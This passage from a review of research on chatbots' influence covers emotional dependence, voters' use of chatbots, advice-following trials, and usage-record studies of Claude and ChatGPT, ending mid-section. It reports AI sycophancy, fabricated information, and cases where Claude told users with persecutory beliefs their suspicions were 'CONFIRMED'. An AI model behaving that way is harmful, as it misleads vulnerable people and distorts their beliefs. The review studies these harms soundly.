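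Psychologists disagree about what to call such strong ties. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating engagement with chatbots as a possible behavioural addiction, meaning a compulsion that doesn't involve a drug. They point to early clinical observations that intensive use may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Their article is a viewpoint and doesn't estimate how often this happens. We can infer little about the average user from such cases, and a trial with 2,000 ordinary adults could easily miss a harm that affects one person in ten thousand.

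*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) uses the word *dependence* more narrowly. People may feel affection for a chatbot and want to return to it while knowing what it is. Emotional dependence also involves how strongly they rely on the conversations to manage distress and whether they keep control over their use. Hours of use don't measure either of these, because one person may spend an hour a day with a chatbot for fun while another spends the same hour because they can't calm down without it.

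By this standard, the British trial is mainly evidence of attachment. It could hardly have detected a loss of control, because the researchers fixed the number and length of conversations and paid people to attend. The trial measured whether people wanted the AI available between sessions, but not whether they would have neglected sleep, work or friends to use it.

Kirk and colleagues call their profile "dependency", but their discussion is more cautious. They note that a stronger dose usually deepens an addiction, whereas their strongest dose put people off. They also found no explicit harm from the warm model. They suspect *displacement* instead, meaning that AI replaces something better for the user, such as exercise or time with friends. This is a reasonable hypothesis about heavy users, but the trial is a poor test of it because fifty minutes a week leaves plenty of time for friends.

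The choice of definition greatly affects the numbers. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence according to the researchers' own questionnaire. The figure in the British trial was 23%. Neither figure is a count of people with a clinical disorder.

High dependence scores are not necessarily bad for people. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* describes a study in which people who scored as dependent on chatbots reported more depression and anxiety. Across all participants, however, dependence had no significant association with mental wellbeing. The study found a direct link only among people who mainly used chatbots to look things up, and for them dependence was apparently associated with better wellbeing.

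## Experiments on AI used for information and advice

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that 89.5% of users' political messages to chatbots asked for information, help with writing or help with documents, rather than a debate. Answering such requests can still change what people believe or do, even if nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them.

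### How many voters asked a chatbot

AISI studied this kind of use around the British general election of July 2024. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) combines a survey of voters with experiments on how much people learn. In the survey of 2,499 eligible voters, carried out in the four days after the election, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

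AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for the public, describes this as information "directly relevant to their electoral choice", but the survey question was broader. It covered any British political issue or current affairs over the previous four weeks, so someone who only wanted a rail strike explained would also count. When asked which sources they had used to find out about politics, only 9% of respondents chose chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. The wording of the question matters more here than sampling error, which is only about 1.3 points either way on the 13%.

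Use has probably grown since. According to Local Government Lawyer, polling by the think tank Demos found that 20% of adults had used an AI chatbot or AI search in connection with the May 2026 elections. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* gives the sample size as 2,005. But the 2024 question didn't mention AI search, so the difference between 13% and 20% doesn't measure how much use grew.

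About half of those who had consulted a chatbot about politics in 2024 thought it had influenced their views, and 40% thought it had affected whether they would vote, mostly by encouraging them to. These answers are weak evidence of the chatbots' effect, because people who look up party policies may already be inclined to vote.

### Chatbots against search engines

The researchers then recruited 1,147 other UK residents for an experiment. Each participant rated 16 statements, half of them true, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants then researched two of the four topics using a randomly assigned tool, either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine. Afterwards they rated all the statements again. The two topics each person had not researched served as a comparison.

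The table gives the main estimates with 95% intervals. They are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, so an estimate of 0.26 does not mean a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale participants used.

| Outcome | Effect of researching a topic | Chatbot minus search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in true rather than false statements | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
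| Progressive rather than conservative views | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |
| Distrust rather than trust in institutions, experts, media and technology | −0.08 (−0.17 to 0.01) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |

Researching the topics made people better informed, and the study found no sign that this effect differed between chatbot and search engine users. Chatbot users were a little faster, taking 17.9 minutes for both topics compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

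The "as effectively as" in the paper's title is slightly too strong. To show that two methods are equally good, researchers choose beforehand a range of differences too small to matter, here 0.05 either way, and check whether the whole interval falls inside it. This interval extends beyond the range on both sides. Luettgau and colleagues take this as support for equality, but it means the data can't rule out a difference large enough to matter. Given a total effect of 0.26, chatbot users may have learned about a third less than search users, or about half more.

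In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic. Neither instruction noticeably changed what people came to believe, compared with ordinary GPT-4o (0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). However, the persuasive model argued for a randomly chosen side, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between the sides. If the model pushed half the participants towards a false statement and the other half away from it, the two effects would cancel out in the average. That could explain why the result seems to contradict the persuasion experiments, in which models moved opinions by about nine points. It also means the result is little reassurance about a chatbot that always pushes the same way.

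### Why the comparison with search matters

Researching the topics also made participants' views more progressive, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The effect of switching from a search engine to a chatbot is the difference between those two shifts, which was close to zero. If the study had compared chatbots only with doing no research, its main finding might have been that chatbots move voters to the left.

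Luettgau and colleagues compared two things that voters actually do, and their survey gives a rough idea of how many do the newer one. In a persuasion test, people debate a chatbot with an assigned side or chat with one about office work, and hardly anyone prepares for an election in either way. The Luettgau study is therefore closer to a population measurement.

For example, suppose that all of the 13% would otherwise have spent twenty minutes with a search engine. At the least favourable end of the interval, each would have learned about 35% less from the chatbot than from the search engine. Averaged over all voters, the loss would be under 5% of what a person learns in one such search session (0.13 × 0.35 ≈ 0.045).

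This still falls far short of measuring what happened in 2024. The researchers asked people how often they used chatbots in general, but the paper doesn't report how often those people asked about politics or what they would have done instead. Some of these conversations may have replaced television news, and others may have replaced nothing. In the experiment, the researchers chose the topics, and the participants were not the voters who had gone to a chatbot on their own. Both sides of the comparison have also changed, since chatbots can now usually search the web and most search engines show AI-written summaries.

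### What a knowledge test can miss

Other experiments have had partly similar results. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two nationally representative experiments in the United States, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google. But the preprint *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* reports that searching through a chatbot turned up news of little relevance and could widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women. In the seven experiments in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), with 10,462 participants, people felt their knowledge was shallower after reading AI summaries than after a web search.

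These findings don't necessarily conflict with the British one. Agreeing that a statement is true takes less understanding than explaining why, so someone could do well on the British test and still have learned little about the subject. The British averages also combine men and women, so they wouldn't show a widening gap between the two.

An average gain in knowledge can also hide rare but serious errors. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on an audit of seven chatbots that Innovating for the Public Good, an American non-profit, carried out before the midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off, because the auditors did some of their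 testing through an interface for programmers. The auditors replied that the ordinary website gave comparable results.

AI could also narrow the range of information people get, a problem that no test of individual knowledge would detect. NDTV's *Narrower Range, Uniform Responses* describes a study led by the University of Copenhagen, which tested 27 models on 155 topics. Every model gave less varied information than a Google search, and even GPT-5, the most varied, fell short by at least 18.7%. If a million people ask about inflation and all learn the same five facts, each is better informed, but they have less to tell one another. The study examined the models' answers, not what readers remembered, so it doesn't show that public knowledge has narrowed.

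A chatbot can also influence opinions through the facts it selects. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written history summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions, even though the questions were neutral and the information was accurate. This can happen without anyone instructing the model to do it, and the developer may not know about it. The effect on public opinion again depends on the slant of what people would otherwise have read.

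### Following personal advice

Some of the same AISI researchers also studied personal advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 UK adults in July 2025. Participants chose to discuss health, careers or relationships, answered questions about their situation, and talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it was told to suggest concrete actions, and whether it received the participant's personal details. A control group talked with GPT-4o about hobbies instead. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

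Of those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about topics such as gardening or films. The difference is 16 percentage points, which the paper also reports as a 27% relative increase. Giving the model personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Nobody checked whether participants had done what they said. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that some may have said yes to please the researchers. A 20-minute conversation can also contain many suggestions, and someone who acted on only the easiest might still say they had followed the advice.

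Even honest answers would not show how much the chatbot changed people's behaviour. Suppose it advises 100 people who sleep badly to leave their phones outside the bedroom, and 75 do so. If 50 would have done it anyway, the chatbot changed the behaviour of 25. The control group can't show how many would have done it anyway, because its members received different advice. The 16-point difference also partly reflects what people talked about, since trying a new recipe is easier than asking a manager for shorter hours, and people with a pressing problem may be more motivated to act.

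A better test would have the model write suggestions for every participant, show them to only a random half, and later ask everyone whether they had done those things. If another group got the same suggestions from a person or a leaflet, researchers could also test whether people follow AI advice more readily than other advice. Luettgau and colleagues contrast their result with older research in which people often rejected advice from machines, but their study had no group advised by humans.

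People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, so the model may have done more than confirm their existing plans. They were also more likely to follow advice when the conversation contained more of it. The researchers caution against reading either pattern as cause and effect, and *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains the general problem. Random assignment shows the effect of being assigned to a conversation, but participants also influence what is said in it. For example, a determined person may ask for more concrete steps and also be more likely to carry them out.

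### No lasting change in well-being

People felt slightly worse immediately after discussing a personal matter than after discussing a hobby (−0.09 on a combined well-being score, interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later, the difference was close to zero (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04).

The paper's full title adds that the advice "does not improve their well-being". As in the month-long trial, every participant talked with AI, so the comparison shows only that talking about problems did no more good than talking about hobbies. Both groups were back near their starting level of well-being by the follow-up, so a large lasting benefit seems unlikely.

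The control group was more useful for detecting harm. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each condition got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety. Since the rates were about the same after personal advice as after a chat about hobbies, the more likely explanation is that some people have a bad few weeks whatever they talk about. Without the control group, the worse scores might have looked like harm caused by the chatbot.

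Advice can also harm someone other than the person who asks for it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice reduced people's prosocial intentions (roughly, their willingness to act for the other person's benefit) in conflicts with others. If a chatbot tells someone she was right to shout at her brother, she may feel fine, but her brother might be worse off, and the study doesn't include him.

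### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested whether advice becomes more influential when the chatbot knows more about the user. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing a relationship topic, such as setting boundaries, with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that had no personal information about them, summaries of their earlier conversations, or a profile from a long questionnaire.

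Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the model each day, found it more competent and useful, and grew more willing to take its advice. They also came to find sharing intimate information with AI systems more acceptable. Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness or to how much people regretted sharing information.

In the month-long British trial, by contrast, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed. The DeepMind study may have ended before the novelty of the chatbot wore off, although the two studies also used different models and questions.

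On the first day, personalisation made people less willing to take advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a model intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. This can't explain the result for the memory group, whose model had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. The researchers note in a footnote that the personalised models had different instructions from the start, which may have put people off.

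The most worrying result is that after five days, people whose model had no personalisation and people whose model had memory reported feeling less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. It's unclear whether the AI caused this, because everyone in the study talked with AI, and five days of questions about one's relationships might make anyone warier of confiding in friends. The comparison between the groups is stronger evidence of an effect of the AI. People whose model had the questionnaire profile ended up more comfortable asking experts than people with the unpersonalised model, so the chatbot's design apparently affects how people feel about asking a human.

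### When following advice is reasonable

Reliance on a chatbot is *warranted* when its advice is good and the person can check it, and *unwarranted* otherwise. A voter who asks how to register can compare the answer with an official website in a minute. Advice about whether to move in with a partner is harder to check, but the person can at least ask for the reasons and see whether they fit what she knows.

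A rate of following advice combines both kinds:

share of advice followed = (share that is good × share of good advice followed) + (share that is bad × share of bad advice followed)

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's advice is good. A discerning group that follows 80% of the good advice and 40% of the bad follows 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76% of the advice overall. An undiscerning group that follows 76% of both good and bad advice has the same overall rate, but acts on nearly twice as much bad advice. This difference is not visible in a study that reports only the overall rate.

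The British study could not show whether participants would reject harmful advice, because they saw hardly any. A separate model checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. The researchers estimate that only 0.09% of the original replies were potentially harmful, and that without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. This is fairly good news about GPT-4o's advice on everyday matters, though not about longer conversations with people in crisis.

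Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and more than 60% of the time even when the consequences were serious. They see this as a worrying sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the risk. They may be right, but someone with chest pains who follows a chatbot's advice to see a doctor is behaving sensibly. High stakes are a good reason to check advice before acting on it, and the study did not measure how many people checked.

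Some evidence suggests that people don't look closely at the reasons given for advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that people followed moral advice from a chatbot just as readily when it came without reasons. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral adviser, so the effect isn't specific to AI. Krügel and colleagues suspect that advice of any kind gives people an easy way to resolve a dilemma. But Akbulut and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice with bad justifications, so people may notice bad reasons more readily than missing ones.

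The most direct way to test for overreliance is to include some bad advice on purpose. At the end of a five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues had participants choose among AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. People whose model had remembered earlier conversations accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the unpersonalised group did, but they may have accepted more of the plausible ones (p = 0.027, in an exploratory analysis). If the researchers had measured only the overall acceptance rate, this would have looked like growing overreliance, even though the extra suggestions people accepted were usable. Such a test is harder to run with advice about health or marriage, because researchers can't ethically give people advice that would hurt them.

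People can follow most of a chatbot's advice without losing control of their lives. A driver who follows every instruction from a satnav still chooses the destination and can turn the device off. She would have less control if the satnav chose where she went, or if she could no longer find her way without it. To detect a similar loss of control with chatbots, researchers would have to find out whose goals the advice serves, whether people still overrule it when they disagree, and how well they manage without the chatbot. People could also lose control while ignoring most of a chatbot's suggestions, if they let it make the few decisions that mattered most.

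## Records and surveys of actual use

In the trials, researchers chose which AI people talked with, usually what they talked about, and often for how long. To learn how people use AI outside trials, researchers can analyse the conversations that AI companies store, or they can survey people.

### Conversations that could mislead or steer people

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

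The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might press her to put economic needs first when she cares more about wildlife, which distorts her value judgement. Or, short of time, she might let it draft a public comment that misstates her position, which distorts her action. These distortions concern one person in one situation, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns people's influence over whole institutions.

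A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with hardly any relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four things that might make distortion likelier, such as attachment to the AI or a personal crisis.
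3. If the potential was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief.
4. Software grouped similar conversations, and the model summarised each group, so that researchers could study the patterns without reading people's chats.

| Distortion | What counts as severe | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
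|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 7,200 conversations (0.5%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 7,883 (0.5%) | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 13,172 (0.9%) | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

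In some of the severe cases, people believed that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others, Claude wrote people's romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one. Some people who had sent such messages came back to say they regretted it.

### From conversations to people

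Sharma and colleagues point out that even at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. The same calculation gives 300,000 conversations a day with people in severe crisis. Both estimates assume that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, which the researchers doubt.

The calculation also counts conversations and not people. If *p* is the rate per conversation, and a person's conversations are all equally risky, the chance of at least one such conversation in *n* is

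1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If every conversation had the same 0.076% chance of being of this kind, someone who had one conversation a day for a year would have about a 24% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99924³⁶⁵). The overall rate would also be 0.076% if only 1% of users ever had such conversations and these made up 7.6% of their chats. Those who chatted daily would then have one about every two weeks. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so their data don't show whether the risk is small for nearly everyone or large for a few.

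### What a classifier's label means

The model's ratings of beliefs mainly describe what Claude wrote. A user may notice that a fact is made up, or may have held a delusion for years before opening the app. About one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs contained signs that the user had adopted the belief or acted on it. For actions, the share was about one in fifty.

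These shares could be too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice has little reason to return and say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their estimates of actual distortion as a probable lower bound. But a transcript can't show that Claude caused a false belief, only that the user expressed it.

Classifiers also make mistakes, and when an event is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false positives than real cases. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 has some problem, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 real cases and about 5,000 ordinary conversations. The measured rate would be 0.59%, almost six times the true rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem to medical testing, where even a very accurate test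 for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings and found that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so the check helps little in judging the 0.076% figure. That figure could also be too low, because the first step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers advise against treating their rates as precise.

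### Did the problem grow?

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of the Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 models, but it happened gradually over several months. People also talked more about risky subjects such as relationships, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

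A change in who gives feedback could produce the same pattern. Suppose that in one month 95 people rate a conversation because Claude bungled a task, and 5 because a personal conversation affected them. If a better model cuts the first group to 45, personal conversations rise from 5% to 10% of the ratings, although nothing about them has changed. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility and say they can't attribute the rise to any one cause.

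Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation. This held even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they regretted an action. As in the month-long British trial, immediate approval is a poor guide for a company training its models, because training on it may reward behaviour that users would later object to.

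### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, used 25 automatic classifiers to look for emotional signs in over 3 million conversations, such as users seeking support or ChatGPT calling them by pet names. The researchers focused on people who spoke with ChatGPT aloud, especially heavy users, defined as anyone who ranked among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day.

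About 6,000 of these heavy users held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Even among them, most people rarely or never set off most of the classifiers. The signs that the classifiers detect appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in over half of their conversations. Over three months, most users changed little, while small groups became either more emotional or less emotional in their conversations.

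This supports the second scenario for Claude, in which a few people account for most of the risk. It also means that looking at the average user is a poor way to tell whether anyone is being harmed.

Phang and colleagues also compared their records with the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI, and the results differed on one point. In a separate set of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in speech as in text. But when researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice drew people into emotional conversations. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose to have it aloud, which could make voice look like the cause in the records alone.

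Participants in the trial also chose how much to use ChatGPT. Those with less social contact at the start used it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and those who used it more lost more social contact over the month (−0.22). The stronger correlation might reflect an effect of ChatGPT, or some event, such as a break-up, might have both reduced people's social contact and led them to use the chatbot more.

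Records of voice conversations in English can't show how common emotional use is among all ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that by 2026, more than half of active users mainly used another language. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that, across all its users, 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, as did 0.03% of messages. The newsletter Platformer reported over 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

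If these people write as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages shows signs of attachment (0.03% / 0.15%). If they write more, the share is lower. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change a good deal as its methods develop, so a higher figure next year would not necessarily mean that more people had become attached.

### Newer records and outside researchers

Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of conversations as emotional or personal. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported that in about 6% of conversations, users asked for advice on what they should do.

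Personal use may not have doubled between the two studies. The later category included money, careers and health, which together made up about two-thirds of the requests, and many questions about a pension or a sore knee would probably not have counted as emotional in the earlier study. The later study also drew its 639,000 conversations from different users, so a few people who use Claude heavily could not dominate the result.

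Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations where people sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of requests for guidance, so sycophantic conversations about relationships were about one in 550 of all the conversations sampled. About 22% of people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, such as from family or a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

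All these figures come from companies that have an interest in how they look. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer scientist, who complains that no independent source can corroborate the figures. Anthropic has since partly addressed this. Its *Enabling independent research* describes how groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups chose their own questions and were free to publish unflattering answers.

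But the groups never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and Anthropic gave the groups the totals and summaries with a small part removed. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude sometimes assumes the worst in its summaries, partly because its instructions slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour. If researchers ask it to name a problem in every conversation, it will always find one.

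That is a reason to be cautious about the finding from this project, reported by Benzinga (2026), that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations. Whether a task counts as consequential depends on the wording of the question and on Claude's judgement. The samples also left out business customers, who presumably delegate much of the work that matters most to the economy. Each study drew a fresh sample, so none could follow a person from one month to the next.

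### Asking people instead

A survey can include people who use several chatbots and people who use none. Before their month-long trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked the 2,028 participants about their previous use of AI. In the previous year, 33% had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. This was more common among younger people, and heavy users of AI in general were 11 times as likely as others to have used it this way.

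The sample matched the British census on standard characteristics, but people who dislike chatbots are unlikely to volunteer for a month of conversations with one, so 33% may well be too high for the country as a whole.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published these figures as a finding about the British public. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the report as drawing on two years of tests of over 30 AI models. According to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*, AISI's figures on emotional use came from a representative survey of 2,028 people. The sample size and percentages match those of Kirk and colleagues, so this is apparently the same survey rather than independent confirmation.

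The Bennett School (2025) at the University of Cambridge reported on another British survey, of 750 people, in which nearly one in 20 said they relied on AI for emotional support. One in 50, or about 15 people, had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person. The gap between 5% and 33% is too large to be due to chance, since each survey has a margin of error of about 2 points. But the surveys asked quite different questions, since someone who once asked ChatGPT how to cope with a bad day has used it for support without relying on it.

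Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that people turn to AI for personal guidance on a range of topics. Among those who used AI at least weekly, 31% used it for personal and emotional support. This is close to the 33%, but it excludes people who seldom or never use AI, so the share of all adults must be smaller unless occasional users seek support just as often. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), which announced the results, describes an increase. Showing an increase would require at least two surveys that asked similar samples the same question.

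### Reconciling the numbers

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Trial volunteers who used AI for support or company in the past year | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | Weekly AI users who use it for personal and emotional support | 31% |
| Bennett School | People who say they rely on AI for emotional support | Nearly 5% |
| *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* | Conversations with Claude that are emotional or personal | 2.9% |
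| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% |

The figures in this table don't necessarily conflict, although someone could quote the top ones to raise the alarm or the bottom ones to reassure people. Imagine 100 people who each have 100 conversations with a chatbot in a year. Twenty-nine of them have two emotional conversations each, four have 58 each, and the others have none. Then 33% of the people have had an emotional conversation with the chatbot, but only 290 of the 10,000 conversations, or 2.9%, are emotional.

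OpenAI's 0.15% is also far below the 23% of participants in the British trial who fitted the "dependency" profile, but that profile included people whose questionnaire answers had hardly changed. OpenAI can count only what people write to ChatGPT, and few people tell a chatbot that they will miss it.

Surveys also miss some use, because people forget brief conversations and some may not admit to seeking company from a machine. Usage records don't depend on people remembering or admitting what they did, but each set covers only one company's customers. Someone who talks about work with Claude and about her marriage with ChatGPT would seem unemotional in Anthropic's records and troubled in OpenAI's.

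Neither method has a control group. In one dataset, 8% of Claude's conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion. But friends also call each other's ex-partners narcissists after hearing only one side of the story, and nobody has a comparably large set of transcripts of those conversations, so we can't tell whether people would have been better off asking a friend.

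In the persuasion experiments, the model argues for a position that the researchers picked. But in records of actual use, Sharma and colleagues found that the most common route to distorted beliefs was for users to bring a belief and look for confirmation, and for Claude to agree with them. Such users already agree with the belief, so their ratings on an agreement scale can't rise much, even if they become much more willing to act on it. A model could therefore do poorly in a persuasion test and still cause this kind of harm.

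## From the effect of one conversation to the effect on a population

Experiments show how far a conversation moves the people who have it, and surveys and usage records give a rough idea of how many people have one. The simplest way to get from these to the opinion of a whole population is to multiply:

population shift = (share reached × effect per conversation × retention × net direction) − displaced effect

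The result is in percentage points (pp) of the agreement scale, averaged over everybody, including people who never talked to a chatbot.

| Term | Meaning | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | The part of the population that has this kind of conversation | Surveys and usage records |
| Effect per conversation | The persuasive effect straight afterwards | Randomised experiments |
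| Retention | The share of that effect left at a later date | Follow-up surveys |
| Net direction | The share of conversations that push one way minus the share that push the other way | Tests of what models say, combined with usage records |
| Displaced effect | The population shift that whatever AI replaced would have caused | Surveys or diaries of what people gave up, and experiments on those sources |

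Net direction is 1 if AI argues for the same side in every conversation and 0 if it argues for each side equally often. If it argues for a policy in 60% of conversations and against it in 40%, net direction is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The figures multiplied together to estimate a population effect all have to describe the same kind of conversation. AISI's survey found that 13% of eligible British voters had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs around the 2024 election. That share shouldn't simply be multiplied by the effects from the persuasion experiments, because presumably few of those voters were talking to a model instructed to change their minds.

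### A worked example

The following is arithmetic, not a finding. Suppose 5% of adults each have one persuasive conversation about an issue. The effect is 9.4 pp, the average in the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, and 40% of it is left a month later. Every conversation pushes the same way, and nobody would otherwise have heard anything on the subject. Then

0.05 × 9.4 × 0.40 × 1 − 0 ≈ 0.19 pp

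Opinion polls could not detect this shift. If ratings are as spread out as in the railway example, comparing two polls of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, more than ten times the shift.

| Change to the example | Population shift |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 pp |
| 60% of conversations push one way and 40% the other | 0.04 pp |
| Equal numbers push each way | 0 |
| Everyone reached would otherwise have read a message for the same side (6.1 pp, half of it left) | 0.04 pp |
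| Half of all adults have the conversation | 1.9 pp |

The experiments estimate the effect per conversation to within about a point, at least for the models and participants they tested. Estimates of the share of the population reached could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a bigger experiment would not make them more accurate.

Equal numbers of conversations on each side of an issue cancel out only if the arguments for both sides are equally persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had four models from 2025 argue against people's existing views on a $15 minimum wage or on cheaper college fees for undocumented immigrants. On average, the models won over about 21 in 100 opponents of these policies, but only about 10 in 100 supporters.

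Public opinion would have moved in the liberal direction with equal numbers of supporters and opponents, but the movements would have roughly cancelled out with two supporters for every opponent. Chen and colleagues can't say what causes the difference. The models may argue better for liberal positions, people with conservative views may be easier to persuade, or the result may come from who signs up on Prolific or from the choice of issues.

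### Opinion points are not votes

In the worked example, two million people in an electorate of 40 million end up an average of 3.8 points higher on the scale, but only those near the middle change sides. The average shift of 0.19 percentage points across the whole electorate therefore does not mean a shift of 76,000 votes.

If ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a rise of 3.8 points would move 3.8% of the two million past the midpoint, which does come to 76,000 people. If most people were firmly for or against, it would move far fewer. Those who switch have changed their minds about only one policy, and they may still vote for the same party because of its other policies, or not vote at all.

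### What it costs to reach people

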